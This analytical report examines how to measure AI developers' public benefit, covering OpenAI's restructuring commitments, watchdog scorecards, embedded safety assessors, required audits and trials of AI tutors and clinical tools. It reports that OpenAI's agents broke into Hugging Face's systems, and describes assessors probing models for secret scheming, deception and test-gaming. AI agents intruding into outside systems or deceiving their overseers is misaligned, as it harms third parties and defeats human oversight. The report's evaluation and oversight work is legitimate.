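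Judging the Foundation by its grants could make it worse at overseeing the company. Almost all its wealth is OpenAI stock. If delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, or ten years of grants at the planned rate. A board that wanted to maximise its giving would therefore have a reason to release the model.

Others object that a company shouldn't be doing this at all. The full headline of *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI* (Bolt, 2026) adds "Not to Further the 'Public Good'". The usual argument is that profits belong to stockholders, who can choose their own charities, and that a company helps the public most by making a good product. Anthropic's stockholders have little reason to complain, because the company's charter commits it to a public benefit and the 5% needs their approval. Citizens might have more reason to, because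 if a $75 billion fund starts making payments to "specific populations", it will be doing what governments normally do, under directors the public did not elect.

If good products count as a public benefit, the amount a developer gives away may be a poor measure of what it does for the public. An AI model that helps scientists cure a disease could do far more good than any grant, and a serious accident could do more harm than grants could repair. A developer that gave nothing away might therefore do more for the public than one that gave billions, but a ranking by donations would place it lower.

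## Checks by attorneys general, watchdogs and outside assessors

An AI developer chooses most of what it publishes about its benefit to the public and how much it gives away. Outsiders have more power to check OpenAI than to check its rivals, because it began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it reorganise in return for the commitments in the restructuring agreements. Since then, critics have assessed OpenAI against those commitments, some of its directors have testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and four outside organisations have agreed to assess its models from inside the company.

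### What OpenAI promised two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated the day before OpenAI's reorganisation. A Delaware Department of Justice press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lists very similar terms. Not For Private Gain counts 20 commitments, excluding standard contract language.

Several provisions protect the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell major assets or create new voting stock. These powers last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which its board can decide to give up.

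When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission. This rule is much stricter than a PBC's ordinary balancing duty, but it is narrow. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's full authority in a September 2024 resolution, which OpenAI has not published.

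The company must also give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But nine directors sit on both boards, so the clause gives the Foundation less power than it would if two separate groups were negotiating.

The commitments on board independence are meant to limit this problem, but none is very demanding. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board decides who qualifies. Within a year, one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance chief helps give.

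The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a significant cut in its own rights, or a move out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. But the attorney general has no veto, and to stop a plan would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court within three weeks.

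### Who can enforce the promises

OpenAI's beneficiaries are in a better position than the Eastern Kentucky plaintiffs were, because Delaware law makes the attorney general their representative. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies these beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so no official represents its beneficiaries in the same way.

California can take a dispute over its agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. But an attorney general has more remedies available than the IRS has when a hospital provides too little community benefit. The attorneys general can also ask questions before anything goes wrong. The company's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

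Investors also have power over the directors who are supposed to protect the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that stockholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but a director who expected to be removed might still hesitate to put the mission ahead of returns.

For now, such a vote would be hard to win. If the Foundation's 26% stake counts and the Foundation votes against removal, about 67% of all shares would have to come from the 74% held by other stockholders, or roughly nine in ten of their shares. The vote could not succeed without Microsoft, which holds about 27%. If the Foundation sold shares to pay for grants and its stake fell to 10%, about three quarters of the other shares would be enough. The Foundation could still appoint directors after the sale, but it would be less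 able to prevent their removal.

The Foundation's finances may also affect its judgement. According to Not For Private Gain, the Foundation will receive extra shares if the value of OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worries that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but that OpenAI already had one and used the form to legitimise profit. He thinks the resulting structure creates friction, but that it "fires on the wrong triggers".

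### A review of 20 promises

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments one by one. The review's five signatories all work for the two advocacy organisations behind the group. They want OpenAI to disclose more, appoint an independent chief executive for the Foundation, and give its safety committee proper resources. They also want the attorneys general to pay attention to what OpenAI leaves out.

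| Verdict | Number | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; control of the company's board; an unchanged, shared mission; publication of the OpenAI Charter; the power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties to the public; charitable assets in California; approval of major changes; the safety committee's place and approval right; its chair's access to meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice; training |
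| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the annual public report |

Anyone can check four of the five "compliant" verdicts by looking up an address, a corporate filing or a web page. The fifth, on the power to halt releases, is based on testimony from Musk's lawsuit.

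The eight presumptions are much weaker. Two of them concern duties, approval and notice, that apply only if OpenAI attempts a major change, and the group knew of no attempt. For the other six, the group had no sign that OpenAI had broken its promise and little proof that OpenAI had kept it. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right.

Missing documents also affect two of the other verdicts. The agreement on resources is private, and OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on the independent committees. Outsiders therefore could not properly check half of the 20 commitments. The attorneys general can see more, because OpenAI had to send California the committee's contract. But the public has to trust them to act on what they read.

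The most important of the doubtful verdicts is on whether OpenAI bases its safety decisions only on its mission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and in November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Not For Private Gain cites the attack and other incidents as reasons to doubt that OpenAI puts safety first.

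However, an accident is weak evidence about motive. Directors who think only of the mission could still be careless, or could accept a serious risk because they believe faster progress would save lives. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need minutes, messages or testimony about why the directors decided as they did.

The complaint about resources is easier to test. The Foundation has hired people to run its grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone oversees the company full time. The safety committee consists of part-time directors. OpenAI could answer the complaint by publishing the headcount and budget for this oversight.

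One of the undetermined verdicts has since changed. On 9 September Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts this as meeting the requirement. California's text requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board and that appointing someone new would not count. Delaware requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and Christiano and the committee's chair meet that requirement.

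### Evidence from the Musk trial

According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data had held up releases many other times, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control has some effect. When OpenAI reorganised, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called that control illusory and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter has since given such evidence under oath, but has an obvious interest in making the committee look effective.

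The testimony leaves out when the delays happened and what caused them, and Not For Private Gain could not find out. The committee existed before the restructuring agreements, so one or both delays may predate them. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would hurt the business much. A three-day delay to finish some tests would be very different from a three-month delay that let a rival release its model first.

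The lawsuit also brought out documents about directors' business interests, which the *OpenAI Report Card* summarises. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Adam D'Angelo (a director) held personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

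These interests bear on OpenAI's promise that a majority of its directors will be independent. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company easily complies under a narrow definition of independence. But a director who owns part of a chip supplier gains when OpenAI buys more chips, and so might lose money by voting to slow down, even without owning OpenAI shares. The House Oversight Committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

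### A harsher report card

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October 2026, a year after the agreements. Its writers had told California's attorney general in a May letter that OpenAI's board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They think it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit, and that the year since the agreements has proved them right. Not For Private Gain is also critical, but it mostly asks for information that could show whether they are right.

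The Report Card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control but not their intent. That seems fair, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still have duties to investors. It is less fair to say, as the Report Card does, that OpenAI appointed Christiano "at the last minute", because by its own account the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The Report Card also suggests that the appointment may have been a publicity move after the Hugging Face incident. That may explain the timing, but Christiano has the same vote whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

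The safety verdict has bigger problems. Its main finding is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. The first part relies on changed wording in the nonprofit's tax return, which is weak evidence. For the second, the Report Card counts four dissolved teams, but by its own account OpenAI dissolved them over roughly two years. The agreements were only one year old, so OpenAI probably closed some of the teams before it made the promises.

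The Report Card is still useful as a list of things for a regulator to investigate. The number of closed teams is weak evidence about safety unless someone also finds out what happened to the teams' work and staff.

### Whether legal form changes conduct

Both scorecards cover one company, so they can't show whether a company without a mission would have behaved differently. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, tries to answer that question in her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group. She compares legal forms across Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and also over time, because OpenAI has changed its form twice.

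She thinks they end up behaving alike because AI is expensive. A developer has to keep raising money for computing power, whatever is in its charter. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary of the report, Lévesque predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But she expects listings to help outsiders, through shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure rules for public companies.

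Lévesque's conclusion that structure alone does not force a company to keep its promises is convincing, and it fits the weak duties in Delaware's law. The claim that structure has no effect would need stronger evidence. Researchers have compared thousands of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and still disagree about how the two differ. This comparison covers only three companies, which differ in size, age and leadership as well as legal form. A list of conflicts in which companies put money first could also miss those in which they quietly did not, such as the delays that became public only because of Musk's lawsuit.

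The companies also influence one another, as neighbouring hospitals do. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman responded to a pledge from Anthropic by making a similar promise to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic made its pledge because of its mission, the mission changed what both companies did, but comparing them would show no difference.

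### Assessors inside OpenAI

Altman made that promise in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
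| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

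The assessors can see things that outsiders normally can't. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with their unedited reasoning and many records of earlier tests. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more material.

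The outside assessors can publish less than they can see. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI has not released. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has the further restriction that it can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

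Both organisations can tell readers about the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

None of the assessors can force OpenAI to hand over a document or fix a problem. Transluce can't halt a release, but it can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which can. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. This link to the committee may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the committee seems to have no staff of its own to investigate.

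Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

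Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but that it falls short of what Altman promised. Goodfire's role is the least independent, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, and the access OpenAI grants then will be a good test of whether it meant what it said.

### Audits that the law requires

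OpenAI can end or narrow a voluntary programme, but from 2028 Illinois will require large AI developers to have independent audits every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) calls this the first state law of its kind. OpenAI has asked California to add independent audits to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

The value of a required audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety framework. OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a second document in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the second document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework.

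In the voluntary policy, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability, and to work with outside testers. In the document that California can enforce, OpenAI omits the promise to stop and writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. An auditor who checked OpenAI against the enforceable document could pass it without asking whether it had kept the stricter promises in the voluntary policy. Section 501(r) has a similar weakness, because each hospital writes its own financial assistance policy.

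### Why a safety audit is not an audit of benefit

Even a thorough safety audit would measure only part of an AI developer's public benefit. An auditor might establish that a model does not deceive its users, or that a monitor would catch it if it did, but would have no reason to find out whether the model had made anyone healthier or better off. Infection-control inspections of hospitals have the same limit, since a hospital could pass every inspection and give no charity care.

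Safety is a larger part of an AI developer's mission than of a hospital's community benefit, because these companies promise to prevent harm as well as do good. A safety audit is therefore relevant evidence, but it mostly measures an output, whether a safeguard works, and leaves unknown how much harm the safeguard prevents. If the law requires the same safeguard from every large developer, complying is not an incremental benefit, because other developers, such as Google, would have to do the same.

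An audit of benefit would need different evidence, starting with which people the company meant to help and how they were doing beforehand. The restructuring agreements require little of this. Only two of the 20 commitments, the annual public report and the private meetings with the attorneys general, require OpenAI to provide information about progress towards its mission. California's agreement does not define progress for either.

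## Evidence of effects on people's lives

Spending totals and the anecdotes in company reports cannot show that people are better off than they would otherwise have been. Researchers have tested a few AI tools in proper trials, which are better evidence about outcomes than the hospital studies described next.

### Community benefit and local health

The duty to assess local health needs was supposed to get hospitals to work on *population health*, the health of everyone in an area and not only their patients. *Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit in the U.S.*, a review of research from 2010 to 2019, describes two early studies that gave reason to doubt it would. Pennel and colleagues read assessments from 2013, interviewed people involved, and concluded that hospitals were unlikely to take up population health work. Begun and colleagues analysed the improvement plans of 23 organisations and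 found that very few addressed the structural causes of unequal health.

Both studies are weak evidence about people's health, because a hospital with an unambitious plan could still run an excellent diabetes clinic. But they make a large effect on the wider population seem less likely, since hospitals rarely fix problems they never planned to work on.

The amount of money is also small. According to *What do nonprofit hospitals reward?*, less than 10% of community benefit spending goes to community health or community groups. The hypothetical hospital from earlier spends $2 million on community health. If 200,000 people live nearby, that is $10 each, and researchers would struggle to detect its effect even if the programmes were very good.

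The money also doesn't seem to go where need is greatest. *Structural Discrimination in Nonprofit Hospital Community Benefit Spending* maps the spending of 2,465 hospitals to 3,140 counties. The fifth of counties with the most spending received an average of $540 per resident, and the fifth with the least received $22. Counties in the bottom fifth had larger shares of Black and Hispanic residents and lower levels of education. These figures are rough because a third of the hospitals filed as part of a health system, so the researchers had to estimate where their money went. However, the estimation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

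Charity care would be easier to test. A hospital that gives free care to patients with incomes up to twice the poverty level bills a patient at 195% of that level very differently from one at 205%, although the two are otherwise much alike. If researchers followed both groups for a few years, the difference in their health and debts would be a fair estimate of the effect of free care on patients near the cut-off.

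### Three trials of AI tutors

Education has some of the clearest evidence of AI's effects, partly because students take tests anyway, but good studies are scarce even there. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* counted more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools by October 2025 but called research on its effects "still extremely limited". Three randomised trials published in 2026 are among the best available. In each, researchers assigned the AI tutor at random so that the groups would otherwise be similar on average.

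| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 maths classes | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | A study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One term |
| Unit assigned by chance | Class | School grade | Instructor |
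| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |
| Use | 69% of students for at least 12 hours | 96% at least once, but seldom after that | About 15% at least once |

The gain in Sierra Leone was 0.26 standard deviations, a unit based on how spread out the scores are. That was enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) equates this gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The uncertainty range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large.

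Google ran this trial on its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, lists 1,637 students at the final test, a loss of about 7%. The comparison is a bigger weakness, because students with Gemini also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and held class discussions, while the other classes had their usual lessons. Some of the gain may have come from those changes. Google makes a similar point when it calls the programme "not a technological fix".

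The Tennessee trial lasted much longer and found a much smaller effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers, in schools' existing daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. Scores rose slightly, by about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy's exercises without AI. The typical student messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

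In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder chose to "anchor on" a larger figure, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The figure is a legitimate one from the study, and Khan labels it as a secondary analysis. But a school that buys the programme should expect an effect nearer to 0.06 or 0.08, because some of its students will take part for less than a year. These figures do not show that the AI contributed to the effect.

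The university result is the most alarming and the hardest to believe. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found that final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations with access to the tutor, based on comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses, the fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

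Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those opened it only once. If that 15% accounted for the whole effect, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Something else probably explains most of the drop, such as differences in how the 30 instructors taught or graded. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but good evidence that many students ignore a tutor they don't have to use.

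By contrast, a newer and larger trial found a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed their own AI tools, from practice tutors to simulated business clients. The researchers excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the exams, which is a reasonable rule but one they had not registered in advance. They also lacked individual scores for students in the AI classes who withheld consent, which would inflate the result if weaker students were more likely to refuse. The estimate from class averages, which covered everyone, was 0.26, so the missing students probably don't explain much of the gain.

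The trials differ too much for their average to be meaningful. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the university trial with a study of middle schoolers, by one of the same researchers, that had more promising results. Results seem to depend at least as much on how teachers and students use an AI tutor as on the model behind it. An AI developer that reported the Sierra Leone gain as its own achievement would be taking credit for a lot of work by teachers.

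### A clinic trial in Kenya

Better work by professionals does not always produce a measurable benefit for the people they serve. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 16 clinics in Kenya. The tool checked the notes of clinical officers, who see patients without a doctor present, and warned the officers of possible mistakes. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

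Independent doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the AI tool. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were uneven. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, so if its patients were unusually ill, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

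A co-author of the study told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as this one had, to detect a meaningful difference. A trial that size might be worth running because the model cost only 4 cents per patient and the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or $8 per failure avoided. The true reduction could also be zero. The researchers found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing, and officers fully followed only about a fifth of the most serious warnings that the experts reviewed.

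### What users say AI is worth to them

Each trial covers only one use of AI. Economists have a broader measure, *consumer surplus*, which is the most a user would pay for something minus its price. If someone would pay $30 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, their surplus is $10. Many people use AI for free, so sales figures don't measure most of this value.

To estimate it, economists ask people whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a certain payment. Users who accept also save the cost of any subscription, so the lowest payment they would take equals their surplus, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. A working paper from the lab, also called *What is Generative AI Worth?*, puts the average at $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million American adult users, the calculation is:

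115 million × $124.50 × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The $98 average depends on a small group of enthusiasts. Slides by the economist Avinash Collis, which use that average, imply that these shares of users would accept each payment.

| Payment for a month without AI | Users who would give up AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
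| $400 | 87.8% |

Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area between the line and 100% gives an average of about $98 to give up AI for a month. Half of that comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the survey tested no prices, and the calculation leaves out any value above $400. Almost half of users would accept $3. The median rose to $11.40 by 2026, but that is still far below the average.

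The $172 billion is probably the best single figure for the benefit of AI to its users, but it relies on their own estimates of that benefit, which may be too low or too high. In the trial by Li and colleagues, students' exam scores rose but their satisfaction with the course did not. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. Those students might have wanted a large payment to give up a tool that was lowering their exam scores.

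### Who gains

The people who use AI most are already more advantaged than average. In a survey of almost 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that about 6% used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives in late 2025. This group was disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated.

People with equal access to AI can gain unequally from it. In Sierra Leone, students who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations from Gemini, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. Google says it wants weaker students to gain more, and doesn't expect better models alone to achieve this. The pattern may be different in shopping, where *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of experiments in online retail, found that AI helped inexperienced shoppers most, for example by interpreting vague searches. It also found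 that AI-written marketing messages worked mainly on people who had bought little before, but persuading them to buy more doesn't clearly benefit them.

The trials in Sierra Leone and Kenya are encouraging for poorer countries, but each covers a few thousand people in a programme with outside support. Neither the trials nor the surplus estimate, which covers only the United States, measures how much of AI's total benefit reaches those countries.

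Extending that survey to other countries would create a new problem, because the payment people demand for giving up a tool depends on their income. A farmer who earns $5 a day might give up a very useful tool for $20, while a lawyer who earns $500 a day might demand $200 to give up one that only saves some typing. Adding up the dollars would give the lawyer's tool ten times the weight of the farmer's. A company whose mission is to benefit all of humanity would do better to report results such as test scores or recoveries from illness separately for each country and income group.

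### Setting harms against benefits

Some harms are as easy to measure as benefits. If an AI tutor raises exam scores in one class and lowers them in another, researchers can subtract the loss from the gain, because both are changes in exam scores.

Job losses are harder to measure. In Anthropic's survey, 64% of Americans worried about AI taking jobs, but that doesn't show how many jobs have been lost. People who used AI daily at work worried less (54%) than people who never used it (70%), which might mean that experience is reassuring or that the people most at risk don't use it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that trials and other studies now cover customer support, software development, legal analysis and writing. A trial inside a company can show whether AI makes its workers faster, but not how many more people the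 company would have hired if they had been slower.

Lawsuits record other harms, such as the break-in at Hugging Face that California is suing OpenAI over. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. A plaintiff may be wrong about the cause, and many injured people never sue because they can't afford to or don't know that AI was involved. Lawsuits are more useful for finding kinds of harm to measure in the wider population.

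Züger, State and Winter (2026) argue in *Impact Matters!* that AI's environmental harms and benefits can "hardly be weighed against each other" on a global scale. They propose auditing one project at a time, with interviews about its goals, management, and social, environmental and economic effects. This would force a developer to explain why AI serves the public better than the alternatives in a particular case, though it would not produce a net total of harms and benefits.

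The largest difficulty in calculating a net total is the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody knows its probability to within one percentage point, and an error of that size can change whether AI appears to do more good than harm. Suppose AI gives Americans $172 billion of surplus a year and costs 100,000 workers $50,000 each, or $5 billion altogether. The net benefit is $167 billion, though the workers who lost their income may see little of it. A 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage adds an expected cost of $100 billion, which reduces the net benefit to $67 billion. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm exceeds the benefit by $33 billion.

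### How much one developer adds

Even a well-measured benefit of AI cannot automatically be credited to one developer, because a rival might have supplied the same thing soon afterwards. Researchers also ask about the incremental benefit of hospitals, but for an AI developer the question includes how much sooner people received the benefit.

Suppose a developer's service yields $60 billion of benefit a year, and a rival would have matched it four months later. The developer's own contribution is the benefit from those four months, about $20 billion in total, because people would have had the service anyway after that. If the developer claimed the full benefit for five years, it would report $300 billion, 15 times what it added.

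The benefit the developer adds is proportional to the rival's delay. A one-month lead would be worth $5 billion and a two-year lead $120 billion. If the rival's version would also have always been 5% less useful, the developer would add another $3 billion a year once the rival arrived.

Harms should be discounted in the same way. If the service costs some workers $6 billion a year in wages and the rival's version would have done the same, the developer is responsible for $2 billion of that loss. But the discount would not apply to a catastrophe that a more careful rival would have avoided.

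Researchers could estimate some of these quantities. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Students in the AI group were randomly assigned a model and did not know which one they had. The study added new models as they came out. With enough students, the same design could measure how much better one developer's model teaches than another's, and how many months a rival takes to catch up. Surveys of consumer surplus could also ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up only Claude, for example, while keeping ChatGPT and Gemini. The total would probably be far below Claude's share of the $172 billion, because most users could switch.

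Google, which ran the Sierra Leone trial, has no legally binding mission. If OpenAI or Anthropic achieved the same result, it would show that their models can help students, but not that their legal commitments contributed to it.

A developer may change its rival's plans, which this calculation takes as given. If the rival caught up in four months only because the first service succeeded, and would otherwise have taken two years, the developer's contribution is $120 billion instead of $20 billion. If the rival skipped safety tests to catch up that quickly, the first developer also bears some responsibility for the consequences, even if its own service was safe.

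A developer that wants credit for improving the industry needs evidence of why its rivals acted. The best evidence would be the rivals' own records from the time, like the OpenAI records that Musk's lawsuit made public. Timing is weaker evidence, because a law or an accident can push several companies in the same direction. For example, Sam Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators followed both Anthropic's pledge and the Hugging Face break-in, and either could have been the reason. A longer list of cases would help. The developer's influence would be the most likely explanation if rivals repeatedly adopted its safety practices within months, when no law or incident gave them another reason to, and were slow to adopt practices that no competitor had tried.

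## A test that could be checked

No one can measure an AI developer's public benefit without first deciding what counts as benefit. Hospitals and their critics never agreed on this. For AI developers, the main options are the board's judgement, a minimum level of spending, incremental benefit, and duties of conduct.

### Four views of what should count

The case for relying on the board is that directors see test results, contracts and internal disputes that outsiders don't, and the best decision for the public may be one that no indicator would record. When OpenAI's safety committee asked for two models to be delayed, any published measure of progress would have shown only that the company was moving more slowly. The American Hospital Association similarly argues that a measure suited to one community can misjudge another.

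But directors feel the same commercial pressure as everyone else at the company. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* discusses "amoral drift", a prediction by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that market pressure and weak legal guardrails slowly destroy a company's social mission. Its example is OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to reinstate him because Microsoft and the staff supported him. Directors may also share the company's assumptions. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" sincerely believe they are working for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

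A minimum spend is much easier to check, because a company either meets it or doesn't. It also guarantees the public something if the broader promises fail, and people who lose work to AI may prefer money now to a promise about the future. After Texas set a minimum for hospitals, those below it tended to give more. However, those above it tended to give less, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a mission to give money away.

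People who favour incremental benefit care about what the mission changed. If a company with no mission would have released the same product on the same day with the same safeguards, the public got nothing in return for trusting the mission, however useful the product is. The other views don't address this problem. But incremental benefit is hard to estimate. Researchers with data on thousands of hospitals reached opposite answers depending on the year and method, and an AI developer can be compared with only a handful of rivals, which copy one another.

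Duties of conduct apply whatever the results. A mission matters most when it conflicts with profit, so a company can promise in advance what it will do then, such as putting safety before revenue. Outsiders can often tell whether it kept the promise without estimating the harm from a disaster that never happened. The hospital record supports this view, because the IRS has enforced the specific duties in section 501(r) but done almost nothing to enforce the vague duty to benefit the community. However, a company could keep every promise about its conduct and still benefit nobody.

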